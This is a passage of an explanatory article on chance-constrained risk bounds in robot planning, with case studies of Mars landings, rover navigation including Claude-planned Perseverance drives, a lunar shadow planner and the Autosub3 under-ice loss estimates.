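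Randomising makes this example much easier. The planner can sort the readings by the distance saved per unit of risk, cross after those at the top of the list until the allowed risk is used up, and toss a weighted coin to decide whether to cross after the last one. Randomising also makes the general problem easier when the robot can see its state. According to Ayton and Williams, the time needed to find the best randomised policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete. For chance-constrained POMDPs, Huang and colleagues cite a proof that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard.

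There are too many policies to check one by one. With two actions and two outcomes at each of ten steps, there are about a million histories of actions and outcomes. But a policy must specify an action for each of the 512 outcome sequences that can precede the last step, and there are more than 10¹⁵⁴ ways to choose those actions.

Ayton and Williams's algorithm, Vulcan, avoids this by testing each history separately. If S is the probability of surviving all the actions in a history, Vulcan requires

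(1 − S) / S ≤ Δ

for every history that ends without a failure. They prove that a policy's execution risk is the average of this quantity, counting failed histories as zero. So if every history passes the test, the whole policy meets the bound. Vulcan can then use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. It can also use a bound that rises with the expected reward, so that a more valuable mission may take more risk.

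The test is stricter than necessary. Taking the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70 meets the racing driver's 10% bound exactly, but Vulcan would reject it because it scores 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%. The difference almost disappears for small risks. For example, a 1% risk scores 1.01%.

The experiments in *Vulcan* include a game in which a player chooses repeatedly among three machines with uncertain payouts. Each play carries a small risk of a breakdown that ends the game. For up to seven plays, RAO* was about twice as fast as Vulcan. With ten plays and a 1.25% risk bound, RAO* needed 3,516 seconds to find the best policy. Vulcan always returned a complete policy within 310 seconds, and its policies earned 1.2% less on average. Ayton and Williams also used Vulcan to plan nine moves for an exploring vehicle. This took three minutes, although the problem has about 3.5 × 10¹³ possible histories.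 But if Vulcan runs out of time before covering every outcome, its guarantee covers only the futures it has explored.

### Newer planners

Several later planners use learning or sampling to solve larger problems. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) introduced RAlph, which plans during the mission and scaled significantly better than an earlier leading algorithm, but requires the robot to know its state. For partially observed problems, *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) cites a 2025 algorithm that plans in belief space under probabilistic constraints and can return an answer at any time.

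*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) simplifies the calculation for robots that move between cells of a known map. The probability of surviving a route is the product of the survival probabilities of its steps. Taking the negative logarithm of each probability turns the product into a sum, which an ordinary route-finding algorithm can treat as a distance.

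*Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a spacecraft to inspect another object in orbit without entering a keep-out zone around it. The operator can change the risk bound without retuning the system. The measured rate of violations was at or below the requested bound in every setting tested, and the safety-aware policies inspected 97.8% to 99.2% of the surface that the spacecraft could see. These results are good evidence that a learned policy can stay within a risk bound in conditions like those tested, but they don't prove that it will elsewhere.

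In *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*, Suganda and Hu (2026) have a robot replan only when an upper bound on its current plan's risk exceeds a budget. Among 30 moving obstacles, the robot collided in 3% of 100 trials, compared with 4% for a version that had only a safety filter on its next action. When the prediction errors changed during the run, it had 83% fewer collisions than a filter-only version. But Suganda and Hu state that their certificate covers one fixed plan and does not guarantee safety over a run with repeated replanning. Accepting each new plan under its own budget caused the trouble on the racetrack.

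### Should the robot get back the risk it has survived?

After getting through the first curve safely, the racing driver could object to the risk budget and ask why the risk taken there should still restrict the second curve.

Part of this objection is right. If the bound is Δ and the robot has survived a risk of r, the overall bound still holds as long as the remaining risk is at most

(Δ − r) / (1 − r)

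Later risk applies only to runs that have not already failed, so the robot may take slightly more than Δ − r. A driver who has used 5% of a 10% bound may take another 5.26%. If the bound is 1% and half has been used, the remaining allowance rises only from 0.5% to 0.5025%. The budget planner of Huang and colleagues subtracts the risk already used and gives up this small gain. Restoring the driver's full 10% allowance would bring the total risk to 14.5%, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145.

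If risk already survived still counts against the bound, identical cars can be held to different speeds even when they face the same danger. Suppose two cars reach the second curve, one having taken the first at 100 mph and the other at 70. Under the 10% bound, the faster car must slow to 70 mph, while the other may drive at 90. A planner with a fixed penalty for crashing would choose the same speed for both, because it considers only future outcomes.

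Even so, a planner that restores the full risk allowance whenever the robot survives a risk does not keep the mission's total risk within the bound. Over 1,000 races, the owner would expect 190 crashes instead of 100. Surviving a risk doesn't justify a fresh allowance, but starting a new mission can, so the owner has to decide in advance where one mission ends and the next begins. In a continuous operation, which has no such boundary, the added allowance δ in an interval risk bound sets the rate at which the robot may take new risks.

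### Can a policy be reckless in one branch?

With a 1% bound, the rover's shortest acceptable policy is to cross the sand whatever its camera reports. The drive is 100 m and the total risk is 0.9%. But the camera reports soft sand 18% of the time, and the rover then crosses with a known risk of 4.5%, although a safe detour would add only 20 m.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a rover must choose between two cave tunnels while keeping its expected wheel damage to at most 5 units. Rocks in a tunnel cause 10 units of damage. Tunnel A has a 50% chance of being rocky, and tunnel B has no rocks. The rover heads towards A and receives a reading that is correct 80% of the time. The expected damage in A is 8 units if the reading indicates rocks and 2 if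 it indicates clear ground. The average is 5, which meets the limit, so the best policy enters A in both cases.

Replanning lowered the average reward in a simplified version of the cave. The original policy earned an average of 12, and choosing B at the start earned 10, but a rover that set off towards A and replanned after each observation averaged only 6.1. The first plan depended on the rover entering A after either reading, but under the later plans it did not enter after a bad one.

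Ho and colleagues solve this by applying the limit at every belief state the robot may reach. At each one, the expected damage from actions already taken plus the expected future damage must stay within the original limit. The same method works for risk if a failure counts as one unit of damage, and danger the robot has survived still counts toward the limit. The method also removes any benefit from randomising, so the planner never needs to choose at random between a safe route and a risky one.

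In simulations of five problems, policies with only the original limit broke the stricter rule in 41% to 75% of runs, while the new policies never did. The original policies were not designed to satisfy that rule, so these figures measure how common the behaviour is, not planner failure. The stricter rule lowered the average reward by 2% to 37% in four of the problems and more than tripled the average loss in the fifth.

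Vulcan has a similar effect when its bound is constant, because it tests every history. For the rover, it would reject crossing after a "soft" reading, where the risk is far above 1%. Its conservatism is useful here because it prevents the robot from accepting a known danger in one branch on the grounds that another branch is safe.

Limiting the risk of every branch can make information harmful, as in Blau's example, when bad news leaves no option that meets the limit. Suppose an aircraft can reach only one runway, and its landing risk is 0.9% on average but 4.5% if a weather report is bad. A planner that applies a 1% limit after every observation must reject the flight. It would accept the same flight if the aircraft could not receive the report, although the overall risk is 0.9% in both cases.

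Combining the overall bound with a penalty for failure avoids both problems. Crossing the sand after a "soft" reading saves 20 m at a 4.5% risk, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for losing the rover is less than 444 m of driving. With any penalty between 444 m and about 18 km, the rover crosses after a "firm" reading and detours after a "soft" one. The 1% bound still allows the aircraft to fly, and if the weather report is bad, the penalty pushes its planner toward the safest landing available.

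## How do Mars and Moon missions set and use risk bounds?

A spacecraft has to land on Mars without help from Earth. When NASA's Curiosity rover arrived in 2012, the descent took 7 minutes and a radio signal took 14 minutes to reach Earth. By the time its operators learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for 7 minutes. A driving rover can stop and wait for instructions, but nobody can repair it or pull it out of a hole, and a replacement would take years to build and launch.

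Ono and colleagues noted in 2014 that people still managed most of the risk in space missions by hand. That was true even of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004 under explicit probabilistic risk limits.

### The landing thresholds for Spirit and Opportunity

The spacecraft carrying the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity could not steer after entering the atmosphere, so operators could change the landing point only by firing thrusters during the flight from Earth. They planned up to six such corrections for each spacecraft. When deciding whether to make one, they considered the probability that the landing would be "in spec", meaning within the landing system's design limits. A probability of at least 91% for Spirit or 96% for Opportunity counted in favour of leaving the course unchanged. Satellite operators similarly use a threshold on collision probability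 to decide when to move a satellite out of the way.

*Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis*, by Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, explains how the team calculated the probability. Analysts simulated the descent many times with different entry conditions, winds and air densities, and fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution to the landing points. In December 2003, the ellipse expected to contain 99% of Spirit's possible landing points was 52 km long and 4 km wide. The analysts enlarged it to 63 km by 9 km to allow for model errors. For example, the added margin covered winds that differed from the forecast by a factor of two. It also included an "arbitrary" kilometre based on experience with earlier landings. The analysts calculated the probability for both ellipses and reported the lower figure.

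Other engineers divided the landing area into a few types of terrain and simulated landings on each, with rocks scattered at random. The overall probability was then

Pr(in spec) = sum over terrain types of Pr(landing on that terrain) × Pr(in spec on that terrain)

The last estimates before Spirit's landing were:

| Terrain | Chance of landing there | Chance of being in spec there |
|---|---|---|
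| Cratered plains | 85% | 97.6% |
| Heavily cratered plains | 13–15% | 97.6% |
| Very rough "etched" terrain | at most 1% | 89.4% |
| Fresh craters, treated as not survivable | at most 0.2% | 0% |

The total is about 97%. Most of the remaining 3% comes from the plains themselves, where 2.4% of landings would exceed the design limits, so a more accurate course could hardly have improved the total.

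Both spacecraft were well below their thresholds before their last course corrections. Spirit's probability of landing successfully was between 38% and 47%, because the edge of an area treated as not survivable ran close to the centre of its landing ellipse. The correction raised the probability to 97%. Opportunity's probability was formally zero, because it was on course to enter the atmosphere more than 2° too steeply, against a limit of 0.75°, and its whole ellipse lay outside the area that the team had mapped. The correction raised its probability to 99%. Both spacecraft were then above their thresholds, and the team made no further corrections.

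The engineers also used this calculation to decide whether to fire one or both sets of thrusters for a correction. Firing both could move the predicted landing point across dangerous ground on its way to the target, so a burn that stopped early could leave the spacecraft headed for that ground. Firing only one set avoided this but sometimes left the landing point slightly off target.

### Where 91% and 96% came from

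A peer review of the landing sites approved the two figures in March 2003. Knocke and colleagues do not explain why the review chose those values, but the gap between them fits the difference between the sites. *Mars Exploration Rover Landing Site Selection*, by Golombek, Grant and colleagues, describes how mission planners narrowed about 185 possible sites to two. Much of the early screening used fixed limits. For instance, slopes had to be below 15° over 5 m, and rocks more than half a metre high could cover no more than 1% of the ground. For the last four sites, the project simulated whole landings. Slightly more simulated landings went out of spec at Gusev crater, Spirit's eventual site, than at Meridiani Planum, where Opportunity landed. NASA chose Gusev anyway, to balance safety against the scientific value of a crater that may once have held a lake.

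The thresholds therefore seem to reflect what was possible at each site rather than a single standard of acceptable risk. On the plains at Gusev, no course could have raised the probability above 97.6%, so the 91% threshold allowed about a 7% chance of landing somewhere the team treated as unsurvivable. At Meridiani, where the highest possible probability was 99.3%, the 96% threshold allowed about a 3% chance.

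The calculation behind the 91% assumed that the spacecraft and its software would work as designed, so the remaining 9% is not a bound on the risk of losing Spirit. It excluded failures like the one that most probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999, when software shut down the engines too early. A landing can also go out of spec without destroying the rover, and Knocke and colleagues write that a spacecraft could have survived a landing in many of the craters they treated as fatal. The simulated probabilities for each terrain varied by about two percentage points from run to run, so the difference between 90% and 91% meant little.

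Both rovers landed safely, but two landings are too few to test probabilities of 97% and 99%. Spirit landed about 13 km from the centre of its final predicted ellipse, at the edge of the one calculated without extra margins. If that smaller ellipse had been accurate, only about one landing in a hundred would have fallen so far out. Knocke and colleagues suggest that stronger winds than expected may have contributed. The extra margins look justified, although one landing isn't enough to determine how large they should have been.

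With two rovers, the chance of both landings going out of spec also mattered. It would have been only 0.36% if each rover had been exactly at its threshold and their errors had been independent. But the rovers shared a design, and the same dust storm forced the team to revise its atmosphere models for both, so their errors were not fully independent.

Not all later landings used a probability for this decision. Curiosity's team decided whether to make late corrections based on the predicted angle of entry, with a threshold of 0.05°.

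### Driving by worst-case geometry

Rovers drive under a different kind of limit. Human drivers plan paths through rocky terrain in advance and allow for uncertainty in the rover's position. When the rover chooses its own path, its software has to decide which ground is safe. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, does this with worst-case geometry. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, called ACE.

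The navigation software on Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity treated the rover as a point and enlarged every obstacle by the rover's radius. This is safe, but it rules out driving over a rock that would fit between the wheels. The software often failed to find a path when rocks covered 10% of the ground, and rocks in Jezero cover up to 15–20%.

ACE checks positions along each candidate path in four steps:

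1. Draw a box around each wheel that contains every point where the wheel could touch the ground.
2. Find the highest and lowest ground in each box.
3. Calculate how the suspension would sit for the extreme combinations of these heights. With three wheels on each side, there are eight combinations per side.
4. Reject the position if the worst result breaks a limit on ground clearance, tilt or suspension angle.

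Calculating exactly how the rover would settle on the ground takes many rounds of numerical optimisation, which is too slow for a spacecraft computer. ACE needs only each wheel's highest and lowest possible positions, because each suspension angle changes in only one direction as a wheel rises.

Suppose a rover's body is 0.6 m above level ground, a rock beneath it is 0.45 m high, and the software requires at least 0.1 m of clearance. On flat ground the clearance is 0.15 m, so the rover may straddle the rock. If every wheel's box contains a dip 0.1 m deep, ACE assumes that all six wheels are at the bottom of their dips at once. The clearance falls to 0.05 m, and the software rejects the position, however unlikely that combination is.

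Otsu and colleagues accept such false alarms because each one causes a detour, whereas a single collision can end the mission. They mention a probabilistic extension, but the version they describe for Perseverance uses no probabilities and sets no risk bound for a drive or for the mission.

Adding a probabilistic risk bound would be hard because, unlike worst-case limits, it could require estimating very small risks. *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2026) reports that the rover had driven more than 45 km by 11 October 2026. If the software checked a position every 25 cm over that distance, it would make 180,000 checks. Dividing a 1% bound equally would allow each check a risk of about one in 18 million, and engineers probably could not measure the errors in a rover's terrain maps well enough to support that figure.

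### The hazard under the surface

In spring 2009, Spirit's wheels broke through a thin crust and sank into loose sand. One of its front wheels had stopped working three years earlier, which made escape harder. After months of trying to free the rover, NASA announced in January 2010 that Spirit would continue as a stationary research station. It could not tilt its solar panels towards the low winter sun, and it sent its last signal that March.

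A check on the shape of the ground can't detect this danger, because crusted sand can be as smooth and level as firm soil. Otsu and colleagues write that the wheel-height limits may need to allow for soft ground, slipping and sinking, depending on where the rover drives. Lowering every wheel's minimum height by 10 cm would keep the body clear of rocks if the wheels sank that far, but it would not show whether the wheels had enough grip to climb out.

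To limit the risk of getting stuck, a planner needs an estimate of how likely the ground is to be soft. Some newer terrain planners make such estimates but limit CVaR, the average loss in the worst outcomes, instead of the probability of failure.

The Spirit rover lost the ability to drive in 2009 and the ability to do science almost a year later, so the date it failed depends on which loss the risk bound defines as failure.

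### Routes from a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance completed what NASA calls the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, JPL engineers used vision-language models, which work with both images and text, to choose the waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human planners normally choose these locations. The models were versions of Anthropic's Claude.

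The engineers gave the model data and lessons from years of driving the rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The model then built each route from ten-metre segments and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. Electronic Specifier's *NASA's Rover completes AI-planned drive on Mars* adds that the model used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a detailed simulation of the rover (a digital twin) and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The rover drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second.

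JPL announced neither a probability of losing the rover on these drives nor a limit on that probability. The digital-twin check was meant to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. The number of variables shows how detailed the check was but doesn't measure the risk. A route could pass every test and still cross weak crust that the engineers had modelled as firm ground. Avoiding visible sand ripples gives some protection against a repeat of Spirit's accident, but how much depends on how often the model misses a hazard. Two successful drives, 456 m in all, are too few to estimate that rate.

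### A simulated drive into lunar shadow

A chance constraint is easier to apply where the main danger is delay. Some craters near the Moon's south pole contain ground that sunlight never reaches, and probes have detected water there. A solar-powered rover must run on its battery in these areas and return to sunlight before the battery runs down. A fault that stops the rover for a few hours does little harm in sunlight but may end the mission in the dark.

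*Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) gives a simulated rover a list of scientific targets to visit in order and a limit on the probability of mission failure. The mission fails if the rover can no longer reach a safe haven in time and with enough energy. There, it must be able to hibernate and still reach a required battery charge by a set date.

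Faults occur at random, on average once every 5 km driven, and each one stops the rover for ten hours. The probability of driving a distance d without a fault is exp(−d/5 km), so the rover has a 4.7% chance of at least one fault while crossing a 240 m map square. It uses 80 W during a fault, so a ten-hour stop in darkness drains 800 of its battery's 7,000 watt-hours.

Before the mission, the planner calculates a recovery policy by dynamic programming. For every location, time and battery level, this policy gives the actions with the best chance of reaching safety. The planner then searches for a route through the targets, assuming that after any fault the rover will abandon the targets and follow the recovery policy. The execution risk at each point of the route is therefore an average of the risk at the next point and the risk under the recovery policy, weighted by the chance of a fault.

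The planner searches backwards from the targets, so when it calculates the risk at one point, it has already calculated the risk at the next point on the route. It discards any point where the risk is above the bound, so it rejects a route with a stretch above the bound even if the route's average risk is low.

In the main test, the rover had up to 82 hours to visit five targets in Cabeus crater. A planner that ignored faults found a 53.4-hour route on which the risk reached 23% near the first target. With risk bounded at 2%, the new planner found a route that was about half a kilometre longer and took 55.9 hours, and the risk never exceeded 1.7%. Most of the danger came from the schedule and from letting the rover enter the dark with so little charge, so a small schedule change removed it.

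Lamarre and colleagues then simulated 10,000 missions with random faults and compared their method with the chance-constrained dynamic programming that Ono and colleagues had used for the simulated Mars landing:

| Planner | Targets visited, on average | Failure rate (bound 2%) | Time to first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamarre and colleagues | 2.77 | 1.5% | about half an hour |
| Dynamic programming | 2.79 | 0.8% | about two hours |

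The older method, which Lamarre and colleagues call more conservative, visited as many targets as the new planner and had about half the failures. The new planner's advantage in this test was speed, which matters more on larger maps.

Replanning weakens the planner's 2% risk guarantee. If the rover recovers from a fault and can still reach more targets, the planner looks for a new route and allows it another 2% risk. If every plan had a 50% chance of running into a fault from which the planner could find another acceptable plan, the total risk could in principle approach 4%. In 10,000 simulated missions, about 150 failed (1.5%), compared with the 200 expected at a 2% failure rate, and that difference is too large to be luck. The simulations covered only one mission with one set of assumptions.

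Lamarre and colleagues also simulated a longer drive, near the spot in Cabeus where NASA's LCROSS mission deliberately crashed a rocket stage in 2009. The risk bound was 5%, and the rover had a larger battery and about 150 hours. One of its two targets was in sunlight for only 34 of those hours, and the other was always dark. The rover had to finish with enough energy to survive the lunar night, which lasts about two weeks. In one of three example runs, the rover visited both targets and reached safety despite six faults. In another, it had two faults, visited only the first target and left early. In the third, it visited both targets, but six faults left it unable to reach safety. These runs illustrate how the planner behaves, but they can't show whether it met the 5% bound.

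In both tests, the bound covers only the risk of running out of time or energy. The planner uses a map with squares 240 m wide, avoids slopes steeper than 20°, and assumes that the rover can drive safely everywhere else. If the rover got stuck as Spirit did, the fixed recovery time of ten hours would not be enough to free it. Lamarre and colleagues suggest replacing the single fault rate and fixed recovery time with a model in which some faults are worse than others.

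### From workshop to flight

In 2012, experts from NASA and universities met at a Keck Institute for Space Studies workshop on resilient space systems. According to Ono and colleagues, the participants concluded that spacecraft able to weigh risks on board would significantly benefit future missions, including a comet sample return and a Saturn probe. They also made chance-constrained planning a core part of a proposed control system, the Resilient Spacecraft Executive.

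No Mars or Moon mission appears to have flown a planner that enforces a bound on the probability of losing the vehicle. The Mars landing planner and the lunar planner have run only in simulation. Kuwata and colleagues used a risk bound to compare designs for a rover that might have launched in 2018, which did not require flying the software.

In late 2023, Perseverance received software that makes scheduling decisions on Mars, so reluctance to let a rover plan for itself can't be the whole explanation. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes how this On Board Planner reduces wasted time and energy. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that it has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%. Engineers can measure that gain within months, but the record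 of a single mission could not show whether the risk of losing a rover had fallen from 2% to 1%.

Ono and colleagues wrote that their own planner could not run on a spacecraft until it was tested with more realistic motion and error distributions, and its very large table of actions was compressed.

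## How has an acceptable probability of loss been used for underwater vehicles?

On 16 February 2005, Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost Autosub2, an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), under Antarctica's Fimbulisen ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet. AUVs work without a crew or a cable. Autosub2 was beneath 250 m of ice, about 15 km from the shelf's seaward edge. A faulty AUV in open water can usually float to the surface and transmit its position, but one that stops under an ice shelf is trapped. Griffiths and Trembanis write in *Towards a Risk Management Process for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* that recovery under ice may be almost impossible or very expensive.

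A formal inquiry recommended a risk management strategy suited to AUV teams and a reliability analysis before any further Autosub campaign. This was urgent because scientists already had funding to take the next vehicle, Autosub3, under another Antarctic ice shelf.

### A limit based on cost

In the centre's process, the vehicle's "responsible owner" first sets an acceptable probability of losing it on the campaign. The lead scientist then lists the missions, with their distances and surroundings, and the engineers estimate the probability of loss. If the estimate is above the limit, the team must reduce the risk or drop missions.

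The acceptable probability of loss limits the risk of only one failure, losing the vehicle, over a whole campaign. Griffiths and Trembanis write in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* that it is based on purely financial considerations: the vehicle's build and running costs, how much it has already been used, and the owner's appetite for risk.

The centre's director, as Autosub3's owner, set four limits on the probability of loss for a 2009 campaign to Pine Island Glacier. The minimum programme included three 60 km missions under the ice shelf, and the full programme added three 120 km missions. The limits were 10% for the minimum programme and 20% for the full one, rising to 17% and 23% if sea ice covered the water in front of the glacier.

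Cost alone can't explain those increases, since the vehicle was the same. Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, attribute the differences to a model that also considers the number of missions and their surroundings. The owner accepted more risk where the conditions were worse, as with the landing thresholds for Spirit and Opportunity, and a limit that rises with the danger restrains a team less than a fixed one.

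### Turning 63 faults into a probability

Autosub3 had never been lost, so the engineers could not estimate its probability of loss from past losses. They had a record of 63 faults, from loose rudders to network failures, and asked ten outside experts how likely each fault was to cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf.

An earlier estimate had relied on Griffiths's judgement alone, which critics considered too insular. The experts came from universities, research laboratories, industry and the military. Eight answered the direct question. Three, including one of the eight, answered a second questionnaire that first asked whether loss or survival was more likely, but the campaign estimate did not use those answers.

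The estimated probability of loss depended heavily on the vehicle's surroundings. On one mission, a recovery line came loose and jammed the propeller. The experts' combined estimate of the probability of loss from this fault was 2.7% in open water, 5% near a coast, 35% under sea ice and 88% under an ice shelf.

The experts also disagreed. When a homing system failed and the vehicle headed off uncontrolled, their estimates of the probability of loss under an ice shelf ranged from 1% to 90%. Some of the disagreement came from different readings of the question. For example, two experts gave a high probability of loss to worn motor bearings that the crew had replaced before launch, because they imagined the fault going unnoticed. One of these two also based some answers on a graph from Griffiths's earlier work, so the new estimate was not fully independent of the old one. Brito and colleagues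 recommended that experts reconsider such answers, but their 2008 figures use the first-round answers.

To combine the answers, they used a linear opinion pool, which is an average weighted by each expert's confidence on a scale from 1 to 5:

P(loss after this fault) = (w₁p₁ + … + w₈p₈) / (w₁ + … + w₈)

They also tried a logarithmic pool, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. If any expert answers zero, the combined probability is also zero. This happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water, so they rejected the method.

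The next step was a survival curve, which gives the probability that the vehicle survives to each distance. Medical researchers use the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate how long patients survive, and count each patient as alive or dead. Brito and colleagues adapted it to count a fault as a fraction of a loss:

S(r) = product, over all faults before distance r, of (1 − Pᵢ/nᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the combined probability that fault i leads to loss, and nᵢ is the number of records (faults and fault-free missions) that extend at least as far as that fault. If 50 records reach 40 km and a fault there has a 40% chance of causing a loss, the curve is multiplied at that point by 1 − 0.4/50, or 0.992.

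An important limitation of the method is that it misses hazards that exist only under ice, such as hitting the ice itself. The recorded faults all happened in open water, and the experts judged only what each would have led to elsewhere.

### Making the estimate meet the limit

The experts fell into two groups, which Brito and colleagues call optimists and pessimists, and each group had its own curve. Without further precautions, even the optimists' estimates were far above the director's limits:

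| Programme | Estimate without precautions (optimists to pessimists) | Test distance chosen | Estimate afterwards | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 26–56% | 28 km | 10% | 10% |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 40–81% | 33 km | 17% | 17% |
| Full, no sea ice | 53–86% | 43 km | 20% | 20% |
| Full, with sea ice | 64–96% | 48 km | 23% | 23% |

The final estimate equals the limit in every row because the engineers adjusted the precautions until the estimate came down to the limit. The owner had set the limits beforehand. Brito and colleagues write that this was done "in a previous exercise", and Brito and Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, also place this step at the start of the process.

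The main precaution was a test distance. The survival curve falls by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km and only about 2 in the next 70 km, because many serious faults appear early. If the vehicle first travels some distance where the crew can recover it, those early faults do less harm. The chance of loss by distance x, given survival to distance y, is

(F(x) − F(y)) / (1 − F(y))

where F is the probability of loss by a given distance. The Kaplan–Meier curve falls in steps and is flat between them, so it can wrongly show no risk over a stretch without recorded faults. The engineers therefore fitted a smooth Weibull curve, F(r) = 1 − exp(−(r/α)^β). With β around 0.5, the risk per kilometre falls as the vehicle travels further.

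Setting the limits first meant the team had to add tests and fix faults rather than accept a risk of 26% or more. But a limit is a weak safeguard if the people who must meet it can also choose the assumptions behind the risk estimate. The final figures use only the optimists' judgements, which for ice-shelf missions came from two of the eight experts. Applying the same 28 km test to the pessimists' published curve gives a risk of about 30% for the minimum programme, although that curve still includes some faults that the engineers later removed.

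They excluded the faults of mission 402, including a flooded actuator (the motor that moves a control surface), because they had redesigned the part. Excluding them was reasonable, but a redesign can introduce new faults. On mission 415, an actuator of a new design overheated on its first use and left the vehicle circling at depth. The calculation also counted successful runs that Autosub3 had not yet made. An alternative version instead included a serious fault from the June 2008 trials and required test distances of 30 to 53 km.

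The calculation also mishandles the test distance. The published figures for a 60 km ice-shelf mission after a 28 km test follow from setting x to 60 and y to 28. This counts the risk over only 32 km, as if the test were part of the 60 km under the ice. But the test was meant to come before the mission, so the vehicle would travel 88 km in all. With x set to 88, the same curve gives a risk of about 16% for the minimum programme, above the 10% limit.

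The error also exaggerates the benefit of longer tests. Brito and colleagues calculate that a 48 km test would have cut the risk of the minimum programme to 3.5%, but they call this an unnecessary use of ship time because the programme already met the 10% limit. With the full distance counted, the risk after a 48 km test is about 14%, and meeting the limit would take a test of more than 100 km before each mission.

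Even if the 3.5% figure had been correct, meeting the limit was a poor reason to stop. Running an extra 20 km before each of three ice-shelf missions would have taken about ten hours in all at Autosub3's speed of 1.7 m/s. Since the limit was meant to reflect financial cost, the owner could have weighed ten hours of ship time against a 6.5-percentage-point reduction in the chance of losing the vehicle. With a penalty on failure, this comparison would have been automatic.

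### Under Pine Island Glacier

The team ran the campaign from the American research ship *Nathaniel B. Palmer* in January 2009. Unusually, there was no sea ice in front of the glacier, so they planned to complete the minimum programme and continue with the full one. After a test mission, Autosub3 made three successful trips, each covering about 60 km under the shelf.

On the next mission, 431, the vehicle's collision avoidance failed and it struck the ice 55 km inside the cavity. The collision damaged its nose and some instruments, but the vehicle returned to open water. It had also discovered a ridge about 300 m high on the seabed, and the lead scientist asked for two more missions to study it, each with about 100 km under the ice.

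The team had to decide whether to risk the vehicle again. Three of the centre's own AUV experts judged that the collision had a 58% chance of causing a loss. The engineers added this estimate to the fault record and recalculated the curve. They estimated the risk of loss at about 5% for each new mission and 9% for the two together, and the director authorised both missions. After a short test mission, both succeeded and brought the total distance under the ice to 510 km.

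The team's figures can also be checked against the original limit of 20% for the full programme. By the pre-campaign calculation, the first four ice-shelf missions had used about 10 percentage points of that limit. Under the rule for risk already survived, the vehicle could then take another 11%, so the 9% figure would fit. However, that figure treats the 48 km test as part of each 100 km mission, as the earlier calculation did. Counting the whole distance raises it to about 15%, which is above the 11% allowed.

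Brito and Griffiths attribute the vehicle's survival to its good reliability, the result of years of improvements. They may be right, but even a vehicle with a 40% risk of loss would survive three out of five such campaigns on average.

The process did give the director a basis for continuing after an alarming accident. It did not predict the accident, because the fault record came from open water, where even a longer test could not have shown how the collision avoidance would behave close to the underside of a glacier.

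### Later predictions and losses

The centre used the process again for a second campaign in 2013. *A Bayesian approach for predicting risk of autonomous underwater vehicle loss* (Brito and Griffiths, 2016) then extended it to conditions the experts had not considered. Its Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, starts with the experts' judgement about a fault under typical sea ice and adjusts it for ice thickness, the share of the sea covered by ice and the ship's ability to break through to a stranded vehicle.

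In one example, where ice about 2 m thick covered the whole sea surface and the ship could barely move, the upper end of the range of loss probabilities rose from between 3% and 10% to between 20% and 30%. The researchers checked that the network behaves sensibly, for instance that thicker ice never lowers the estimated risk, but they did not test its predictions against actual losses. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* also describes the test distance as having "proved effective" in 2009, but the known events of that campaign offer little support for this, because the one serious incident happened deep under the ice, long after any test was over.

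Predictions have been compared with outcomes for another vehicle, Nereid-UI, which was built to work under ice either on a thin optical fibre or on its own. Before it had any operating history, five experts estimated the probabilities of 113 possible failures for a 20-hour mission under ice. Brito and Chang (2018), in *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk*, divided the experts into optimists and pessimists. The optimists' combined estimates gave a 55% chance of losing the vehicle and the pessimists' gave 91%, or 18% and 45% when converted to a five-hour mission.

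Nereid-UI then made 16 dives, of which 15 succeeded and one ended immediately because of a software setting. Brito and Chang still conclude that the pessimists were more reliable, and that early missions in extreme conditions should use pessimistic estimates.

Their statistical test doesn't support this. They calculated that a vehicle with a success rate of 15 in 16 has a 38% chance of succeeding exactly 15 times in 16 attempts, and multiplied 38% by 16 to get six "expected" successes. They then compared six with the most likely number of successes under each group's estimate, which was 13 for the optimists and nine for the pessimists. But the vehicle actually succeeded 15 times, so the optimists were closer.

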